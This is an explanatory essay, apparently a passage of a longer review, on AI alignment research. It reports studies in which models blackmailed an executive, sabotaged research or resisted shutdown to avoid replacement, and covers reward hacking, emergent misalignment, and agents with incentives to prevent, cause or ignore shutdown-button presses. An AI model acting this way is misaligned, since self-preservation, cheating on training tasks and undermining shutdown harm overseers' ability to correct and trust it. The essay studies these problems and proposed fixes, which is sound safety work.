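The danger would be greater if a model also cared about its future scores, because controlling the grader would then secure all of them. It would also be greater if the model sought approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals or gaining influence later. Such a model would have no reason to keep behaving well once its overseers could no longer affect what it cared about. The method used on o3 can't distinguish this model from one that values approval for its own sake, since both do what the grader rewards while supervised.

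Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes ways that AIs motivated mainly by doing well in training and evaluations could lead to human disempowerment. It presents the analysis as speculative and describes the misalignment of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent". Some models have become more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat in training, so cheating may cause worse goals even when it doesn't indicate that a model already has them.

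Ordinary cheating raises a model's score on the current task, so it can't show whether the model wants anything beyond that. If a model gave up some of its score to gain influence later, that would be better evidence that it wants control. For example, it might do a task badly to keep its access to a computer, or spend effort weakening a monitor that would only be used on future tasks.

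## What training text teaches a model about AI

Before a model is trained with rewards, it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Some of this text is about AI, including novels about murderous computers, news stories, and research papers about the risk of machines deceiving their makers. Some researchers suspect that a model learns from such text how people expect an AI to behave, and then behaves that way. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If they are right, warnings about dangerous AI could make AI slightly more dangerous, and developers could make it safer by using better training text.

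### How characters in text become the assistant

To predict text well, a model has to work out what sort of person wrote it, because a cautious doctor and a swindler will continue a letter differently. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) calls a speaker's lasting traits, values and style a persona. It describes the persona selection model, a theory that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas and that post-training builds the assistant out of personas the model already knows.

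A base model prompted with "You are an AI assistant" continues the text according to its alignment prior, the behaviour it predicts for such a character. Post-training then uses many conversations with a helpful assistant, which makes some characters much more likely than others. But conversations about recipes and spreadsheets are equally consistent with an honest assistant and with one that is helpful until somebody threatens to switch it off. In situations that post-training doesn't cover, the earlier training text may determine which of the two the model acts like.

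Models can also pick up traits from human characters in their training text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on very short stories in which helpful human characters have an odd trait, such as talking about bees when someone tells them not to do something. The assistant then showed traits like these in ordinary conversations. In one example, it gave sensible safety advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user was rude.

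### Changing what a model reads about AI

Retraining a leading model without its science fiction would be extremely expensive, so Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 500 billion tokens (fragments of words) of web text, followed by 50 billion in midtraining. What differed was the text about AI:

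- One model got ordinary web text.
- For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove discussion of AI and of hostile machines such as HAL 9000. This took out about 9% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with more of what remained.
- The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which other AI models had written. In one set the AI characters behaved badly, and in the other they behaved well, often after considering the bad option.

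The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two answers. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make that successor loyal either to the developers' written principles or, secretly, to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

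| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better test, because a model may answer the other questions by remembering how thousands of stories about almost the same situation end. On the right-hand questions, text about well-behaved AIs still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, but text about badly behaved AIs made no difference. So the evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones do harm. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the rate on both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed neutral and admiring discussion as well as hostile discussion, so we can't tell which kind mattered.

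Two-option questions have limits as well. A model that chose at random would choose badly about half the time, and so would one that always picked the first answer, since the researchers presented the options in both orders. The ordinary model's rates of 45% and 40% are close to this, so they may reflect a small model's confusion as much as an expectation that AIs behave badly. They don't mean that it would misbehave in nearly half of real situations. Picking an action from a list also takes no planning or skill. And because training was expensive, Tice and colleagues could not repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance.

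The benefit of good examples lasted through post-training. After all four models had been trained on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between answers, the researchers instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model that had read good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had read bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. This may be because a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it.

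Adding the good examples lowered scores on seven tests of ability only slightly, by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Timing seemed to matter little. Post-trained models chose badly 13.2% of the time when the good examples had been spread through all of base-model training, and 15.2% when they came only in the last 1%. If this holds for other models, developers could improve an existing base model without starting again.

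### Larger models and earlier training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. One copy of the model was trained on 340 million tokens of good examples, a second on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics, coding and other problems, with no safety training.

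On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on good examples did about as well as the copy trained on bad ones, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. When the copies had to act as agents, their average results were indistinguishable. The reinforcement learning affected results on these tests more than the documents did.

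This result supports an objection from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment and that post-training matters much more. As evidence, it points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be, not like the Terminator. This is a fair point about ordinary conversations, but it is less convincing about unusual situations, where post-training may have taught the model little and a single bad decision could do great harm.

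The OpenAI experiment also used only one kind of document and added it late. Minder and colleagues found that timing can matter a great deal. They inserted a short comment into each of about 10% of their pretraining documents. In these comments, an assistant writing in the first person judged the content against a written set of principles. A special marker preceded each comment and later introduced the assistant in conversations. Their larger models had 3 billion weights and learned from 500 billion tokens.

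Models that read these comments from the beginning of pretraining made safer choices in moral dilemmas that their training hadn't covered, but models that read them only at the end did not. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment to 19 in the larger one. Late training was enough, however, for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

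Tice and colleagues found that late training worked nearly as well, but their questions closely resembled their documents. Perhaps a model can learn the right answer to a familiar question late in training but needs longer to learn broader values. But Minder and colleagues used small models and post-trained them only on example conversations. Nobody has shown that values learned this way survive the long reinforcement learning that leading models now go through.

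### The blackmail experiment

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether sixteen models would harm people to avoid being replaced. In the best-known scenario, the model monitors email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. It learns that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

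The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to reach its goal, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would blackmail anyone in real use. Anthropic said it knew of no real cases. In its original report, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces in part, the company wrote that the behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning".

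The models' written reasoning often fits that description. In one example, the model writes that its goal is to serve American interests, which it can't do once it has been shut down. It calls blackmail ethically grey, then decides to go ahead. Omohundro's chess robot would reason this way, but so would a machine in a novel, so the transcript alone can't show whether the model worked out the value of survival for itself or was continuing a familiar kind of story.

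### Why Claude blackmailed people

In a May 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three possible causes. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Training for other abilities might have had bad side effects. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of conversations without tools, while the blackmail test required the model to act on its own.

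They concluded that the gap was largely responsible, and gave three pieces of evidence:

- In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have attached good behaviour partly to one named character. The rate was still fairly high under the name Claude.
- Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the later training stayed the same and the stories were not about blackmail.
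- Behaviour improved during reinforcement learning even in a model without special preparation, so the rewards didn't seem to be encouraging blackmail.

The last of these is the weakest. All the training tasks targeted harmlessness, so the results can't rule out a bad effect from training for other abilities.

The researchers then tried the obvious fix of training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 near-copies of the tests in which the AI did not misbehave. Average misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. In many of the training examples, the AI simply ignored the chance to misbehave and carried on with its task.

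So the researchers generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the AI to think about its values, then deleted those instructions before training. The AI's answers now explained why it would not misbehave, and the rate fell to about 3%.

The best results came from a dataset in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice, even though this dataset looked nothing like the tests.

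| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More near-copies with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude had rewritten the advice in each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

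A model's good results on a test are more convincing when its training did not resemble the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of a blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the value of reasons on a much simpler habit. They trained a small model to put the answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10% of its answers. When each example also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box, it boxed 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence about the question being one of a larger set raised the rate to 62.5%, and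 de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. So some of the benefit of adding reasons may not come from what the reasons say. They also found that fuller reasons strengthened a habit of arguing against being shut down, so the technique works for bad values too.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with fictional stories. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests they had not fully taken on the character.

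According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations. The test is also famous, so newer models may have been trained on text about it.

These experiments don't show that science fiction taught Claude to blackmail, although Anthropic encouraged that claim. The Next Web quotes the company's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The study says only that Claude most likely learned its expectations from science fiction. Nobody tested the claim by removing the science fiction and training Claude again. Good stories reduced the blackmail, but they could have done so even if bad stories hadn't caused it. Claude's training text also includes plenty of thrillers in which cornered people blackmail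 one another, and these could have taught it the same behavior.

### Putting goals into words

Developers can also try to use text to shape a model's character on purpose. Anthropic's constitution is a long document of values and principles for Claude. Amodei explains that it mostly avoids listing rules, such as one against helping someone hotwire a car. It instead describes the character Claude should have, with reasons and examples, because nobody can list every situation in advance. During post-training, the model consults the document as it completes tasks, and training rewards it for following the principles. Amodei said a feasible goal for 2026 was to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution.

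This method specifies goals through text, which avoids some of the problems of a numerical reward because a paragraph can explain what a rule is for. A model can memorize a text without acting on it, but in experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less.

Model-spec midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, trains a model on documents that explain the behaviour in its later training examples. A model spec is a developer's written account of how a model should behave. Suppose every later example shows an assistant recommending cream cheese. Those examples would fit a preference for either cheap food or American food. If the model is first trained on documents that explain the recommendation by the cheese's low price, it should favour affordable things in general.

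Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this experiment on six models. If the documents really help a model to interpret the examples, the two together should do more than the sum of what each does alone. They measured

extra effect = (both) − (examples only) − (documents only) + (neither)

where each term is the strength of the trait after that training. With six models and two traits there were twelve results. Six were clearly above zero, one was marginal, and five could not be told apart from zero. In the Llama model, for example, the effect was 0.16 for favouring America and −0.04 for favouring affordability.

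The method did better on tests like the blackmail scenario. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, initially misbehaved 67% of the time. Training on good examples reduced this to 44%, and training on documents before the examples reduced it to 6%. But when Baines and colleagues reversed the behaviour in 2% of the examples, the rates rose to 65% without the documents and 31% with them. When they reversed 20%, the rate returned to 67% even with the documents.

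A further experiment shows why a few contrary examples can have such a large effect. Baines and colleagues invented a job in which the model chooses crews for trading ships. They wrote documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew. When the two later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the cheapest crew was chosen even though the charter favoured another. With this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

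A preference for low prices fits all 8,192 of these examples, while the charter fits only 98% of them, so the training favours that preference. A small share of grading mistakes can favour reward-seeking in the same way. In conversation, the model trained on the changed examples explained and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

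The documents also gave limited help with rules that the examples never illustrated, raising the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Most of these results come from single training runs in one simple setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading companies have better methods. Still, real training data surely contains examples that contradict the developer's principles, and the method seems poorly protected against them.

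### When narrow training has broad effects

Training can also change a model's character without anyone intending it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues trained a model with 120 billion weights to give dangerous advice about money, medicine and extreme sports. The model then behaved badly an average of 41% of the time across six tests of other kinds of misbehaviour.

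One possible explanation involves personas. A careless or malicious character would give bad medical advice, so training a model to give such advice makes that character more likely to shape its answers to other questions too. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) adds some support. GPT-4.1 models with this problem rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and their ratings shifted back after corrective training.

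*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained 17 models on 32 datasets, some of them harmless, and looked for 16 kinds of bad behaviour. About 22% of the combinations in their test set showed a significant increase. Leading models could not predict which ones by reading the training data. On a balanced set of questions, where guessing would be right half the time, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. A purpose-built forecasting system reached 69.7%. Developers therefore can't rely on inspecting their data to find the problem before training.

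Cheating in training can have the same effect. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied a model in some of Anthropic's real training environments. As Amodei describes it, the researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible and rewarded. Claude cheated, concluded that it must be a "bad person", and went on to behave destructively in other ways. When the researchers instead asked Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments, it still learned to cheat but did not become destructive in other ways.

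A crude calculation shows how a change of instructions could do this. Suppose a model's expectations are 95% an honest assistant and 5% a dishonest one. When told not to cheat, the honest character does so 1% of the time and the dishonest one 50%. After one cheat, the probability of the dishonest character is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%

If the instructions ask for cheating, both characters do it equally often, and the probability stays at 5%. Training doesn't perform this calculation, but it may reward whichever character makes the behaviour likely.

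Researchers call this method inoculation prompting, and it may hide some bad behaviour instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common remedies, the behaviour can return when something in the prompt resembles the training. O'Brien and colleagues saw this with a related method that used midtraining to teach a model that bad behaviour belonged only to a "quarantine" mode with its own made-up word. Outside that mode, average misbehaviour on the six wider tests fell from 41% to 17%, but it rose to 37% when a prompt merely mentioned quarantine in ordinary English. The method also worked poorly on a smaller model from the same family. Tice and colleagues report that pretraining on text about well-behaved AIs did not protect their models from emergent misalignment.

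Some critics say that experiments like the blackmail test trap a model into behaving badly. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers recognise only afterwards. The cheating study is better evidence for this than the blackmail test because it used real training environments.

### Many motives instead of one goal

These results bear on the classical argument's account of an AI's mind. In one version of that argument, a model practises thousands of different tasks during training, learns that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and keeps seeking power afterwards. Amodei objects that this assumes the model consistently pursues a single, narrow goal. Anthropic's research on personas suggests instead that models have many humanlike motives.

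The effect of Claude's name supports his view, since a system with one fixed goal would have little reason to behave better just because a story calls it Claude. A model with many motives is also less likely to find a takeover worthwhile, because it has more to weigh against the gain.

But humanlike motives can be dangerous. Amodei imagines a model that reads about animal rights and decides that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or one that thinks it is in a video game and must defeat every other player. A model might also develop a paranoid or violent personality. It could even seek power because its character enjoys power, as some people do. The objections to instrumental convergence don't apply to such a model, because it doesn't seek power as a means to another goal.

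Amodei's version of the danger is therefore harder to refute than the classical one. It is also harder to estimate, because it gives no reason to expect any particular model to have a destructive character. He compares a destructive model to people who were raised with values that forbid severe harm but do it anyway, whether because of their brains, past mistreatment or a bad environment.

His objection is also less reassuring if the inherited characters don't survive as the amount of reinforcement learning grows. Kutasov and colleagues found that good behaviour lasted when later training rewarded it. In the OpenAI experiment, the effect of the documents mostly faded with later training on mathematics and code. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, 2% of the examples that contradicted the documents was enough to change what the model did. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe that their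 methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it. A model that spends most of its training earning rewards may end up less like the characters it read about and more like the single-minded optimiser of the classical argument.

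## Designing systems that accept shutdown and correction

Developers can't be sure what goals training has produced, so they need to be able to correct a system after they discover a mistake. A programmer can stop ordinary software and change it, but this is harder with a system that understands that people might stop it and is able to interfere. Some researchers therefore try to design agents that have no reason to interfere, even if their goals are wrong.

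### Four requirements

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the usual reasons to resist. The paper lists four minimum requirements, and an agent that simply maximises a goal has a reason to break all of them. One example is an agent that wants as many software tests as possible to pass, although its developers wanted software that works.

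1. **It must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off.** If the developers give this agent a new goal, it will stop working on the old one, and fewer tests will pass.
2. **It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers.** They will correct the agent if they find out what it is aiming for, so it does better by hiding this.
3. **It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault.** A broken off switch makes an interruption less likely, and repairing it takes time that the agent could spend on tests.
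4. **It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.** A helper that nobody can switch off will probably get more tests to pass than one that people can.

Even if the agent knows that its developers wanted it to have a different goal, it judges any change to its goal by the goal it has now.

Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that never has an incentive to deceive or interfere than penalise it for doing so. They think a penalised agent would look for ways to influence people that don't meet the programmers' definition of deception. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element.

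Another proposed remedy is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal, but such an agent can still resist shutdown. One example is an agent that must maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being turned off, since that would stop it from drugging them. Its uncertainty doesn't correct the designers' mistake, because it is uncertain only about how to satisfy people, not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

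### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues then studied a small part of the problem, an agent with a single shutdown button. The agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's standards. The researchers gave the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button, and a separate reward for shutting down if somebody does. The size of that reward is hard to choose.

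For example, suppose that the agent's task is worth 10 and that it expects a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. By spending effort that reduces the value of its task to 9, it can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If the reward for shutting down is *c*, its expected utilities are:

- leaving the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*
- preventing a press: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*
- causing a press: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c*

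The agent does best by preventing a button press if *c* is below 7.75, and by causing one if *c* is above 10.25. In the second case, it might deliberately do something harmful so that people press the button. The safe range between these values shrinks as the agent loses less by interfering. If it loses nothing, only a reward of exactly 10 works.

Utility indifference, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed, adjusts this reward automatically. When somebody presses the button, the agent receives compensation equal to what it would have expected if nobody had pressed it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets three aims for such a design: the agent should not want to prevent a press, should not want to cause one, and should want to keep the button working even if it can modify itself.

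Compensation can achieve the first two aims in simple cases, but not the third. An agent with full compensation plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to spend effort maintaining the shutdown mechanism. If it can save a minute by building a new helper without an off switch, it will do so.

A simple version of the method can also give the agent a reason to get the button pressed. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and the compensation for a press equals the average value of the outcomes in which nobody presses the button. That average is normally 5. If the agent can get somebody to press the button whenever the project fails, the average includes only successes and rises to 10. The agent then receives 10 whether the project succeeds or fails.

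### The off-switch game

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown learns nothing when a person switches it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) wanted to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. In their model, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what she wants. It can act immediately without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off, and her choice is evidence about what she wants.

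Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to her and she always judges correctly, she allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfect judge, and that it does strictly better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

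Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring beats acting only when *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 90% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10*e*, so *e* must be below 0.1 for deferring to be better. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that favours acting will defer only if the person's chance of error is smaller than the robot's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong.

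| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

Ignoring people is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot has the same incentive. Suppose a robot is 99.9% confident that its actions are good, but they are good only 70% of the time, and its overseer errs 5% of the time. The robot acts without asking, which is worth 4 on average, when deferring would have been worth 6.5. In this game, a robot has the least incentive to accept correction when it is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to correct it.

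*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that the limit can be lower still. In one example, an AI assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% confident that she would want it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. Rob does better to book without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%. The limit is so low because a bad booking loses only 5 on average, while missing a good one loses 45. An answer could mislead because Rob mishears Alice, or because she is deceiving Rob or herself.

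An agent can also listen to a person without deferring to them. If the chance of a misleading answer is 2%, Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, but it will book the hotel whatever she says. Not every agent would want to listen, either. The argument that information always helps assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating can take an impractical amount of computing, so a realistic agent might doubt that it will update correctly. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may also avoid evidence that could mislead it.

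Neth's final objection is about the robot's starting beliefs. The game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down exactly what people want. But if people's signals can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs about what they want, and these may be just as hard to get right. Neth gives the example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot confident enough that people would accept this might go ahead without asking, even if it would defer in nearly every other case.

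*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) studies a version of the off-switch game in which the person and the AI each know things the other doesn't. Letting them communicate never lowers the expected payoff, but limited communication can make the AI defer to the person less. This could happen if the AI learns from a short message most of what it would have learned by waiting, so it no longer waits. Designers who judge a system only by its results might then remove some of people's control without noticing.

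### Thornley's theorems

The game assumes that the robot is already trying to do what people want. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers a much wider class of agents, which can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get somebody to press it. Thornley makes six assumptions about such an agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
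- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind which of them becomes more likely.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting whichever of two prospects it prefers.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it prefers what happens afterward.

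This conclusion doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way, but another theorem shows how rarely an agent would lack a preference. The theorem also assumes completeness, meaning that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. For example, an agent that always prefers to discover more facts might discover between 0 and 5 in a short run and between 0 and 5 in a long one, which makes 36 pairs of a short run with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of these pairs, so it prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

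Another theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more to interfere with the shutdown button, though patience also makes them more useful. A useful agent should be willing to forgo finding 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. In Thornley's example, an agent this patient will also forgo the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101.

These results help organise the search for a solution, because any design that avoids their conclusion must violate at least one of their assumptions.

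| Assumption | Proposal that gives it up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences don't depend on the other options | Utility indifference | The agent doesn't look after its switch |
| No dislike of interfering for its own sake | Training the agent not to interfere | The dislike may be too narrow or too weak |
| Completeness | Agents that don't compare short runs with long ones | They miss benefits that need a longer run |
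| Patience | Agents that care mainly about the near future | They are less useful |

The off-switch game and designs that make shutdown the system's goal can keep all these assumptions. They instead try to make the agent prefer shutdown in the right circumstances.

### Agents that don't compare short runs with long ones

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), gives up completeness. It recommends training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life, from when it starts until somebody shuts it down. A POST agent prefers some lives to others of the same length but has no preference between any two lives of different lengths.

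Here, having no preference means choosing at random. Thornley compares it to a person who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. These choices are possible and fairly normal, but no set of ordinary utilities can describe them, since pistachio would have to have the same utility as both kinds of mint.

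Suppose, for example, that an agent wants paperclips. It will make 10 if people shut it down tonight and 100 if it runs until next week, and it thinks the two are equally likely. It could resist shutdown and raise its chance of running until next week to 90%, but the effort would leave it with 5 fewer paperclips in either case. An ordinary maximiser would resist, because it would average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 95 = 86 paperclips by resisting and only 55 by doing nothing. A POST agent that also meets Thornley's other conditions compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Resisting would leave it with 5 paperclips instead of 10 if it is shut down tonight, and 95 instead of 100 if it runs until next week, so it doesn't resist.

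Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions lead the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. The agent behaves as if it were sure that nothing it does can affect when it is shut down. The proposal's main attraction is that this works even for an agent with a bad goal, such as making paperclips. Designers don't have to teach the agent a complicated idea like "resisting shutdown", which could include threats, decoy buttons and misleading arguments.

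The training method gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing to run for the same length of time before shutdown, and prevents it from remembering which lengths it chose before, so its best strategy is to choose at random. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid, and Thornley reports that it worked well. *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to more complex learning agents and language models. But an agent that chooses at random in a grid may not do the same when it has learned much richer goals.

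The guarantee also rules out only cases where the agent would give something up to change how long it runs, so it helps less if the agent can block a shutdown without giving anything up or as a side effect of pursuing something else. It covers shutdown but not the other requirements of corrigibility, such as accepting a new goal or repairing a broken switch. The agent's indifference to probabilities is another concern. If people order a shutdown that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the agent may spend its last minutes preparing to run for a long time, even though it will almost certainly be shut down.

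### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes this last criticism of POST and offers a different method. The method modifies nearly any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates, including new goals and shutdown. The only restriction is that the original goal must not include its own preservation as an end in itself.

The method first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so the agent has no reason to put effort into preventing updates in other ways. The designers then estimate how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates. They give the agent that amount of reward as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses the update, and add a small bonus if it accepts.

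Hudson's example is an agent in a grid that wants to reach a target. The direct path crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a detour takes the agent past a button that disables the tile. With some made-up values and a bonus of 1, the choices look like this:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
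| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Disable the tile first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Disable the tile first, accept shutdown | 8 | 9 |

The agent now does best by going directly to the target and accepting any shutdown on the way. It maximizes only its immediate reward, but that reward already includes an estimate of the action's long-term value, so the agent can act with foresight without having an incentive to survive.

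Hudson proves that a goal transformed in this way gives the agent no reason to avoid updates people send through an approved channel. Until such an update arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have with the original goal. It also has no reason to tamper with its own reward, because it receives the reward before its action takes effect. An extension covers other agents the agent builds, but it assumes designers can list the actions that would create an agent that resists correction.

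These results describe what the goal rewards, but training might not produce an agent that pursues that goal. They also require that disrupting the update channel lowers the agent's reward at least slightly, because the small bonus gives it no reason to avoid an action that happens to block updates without lowering its reward. An agent that accepts correction may also do a lot of damage before anyone tries to correct it.

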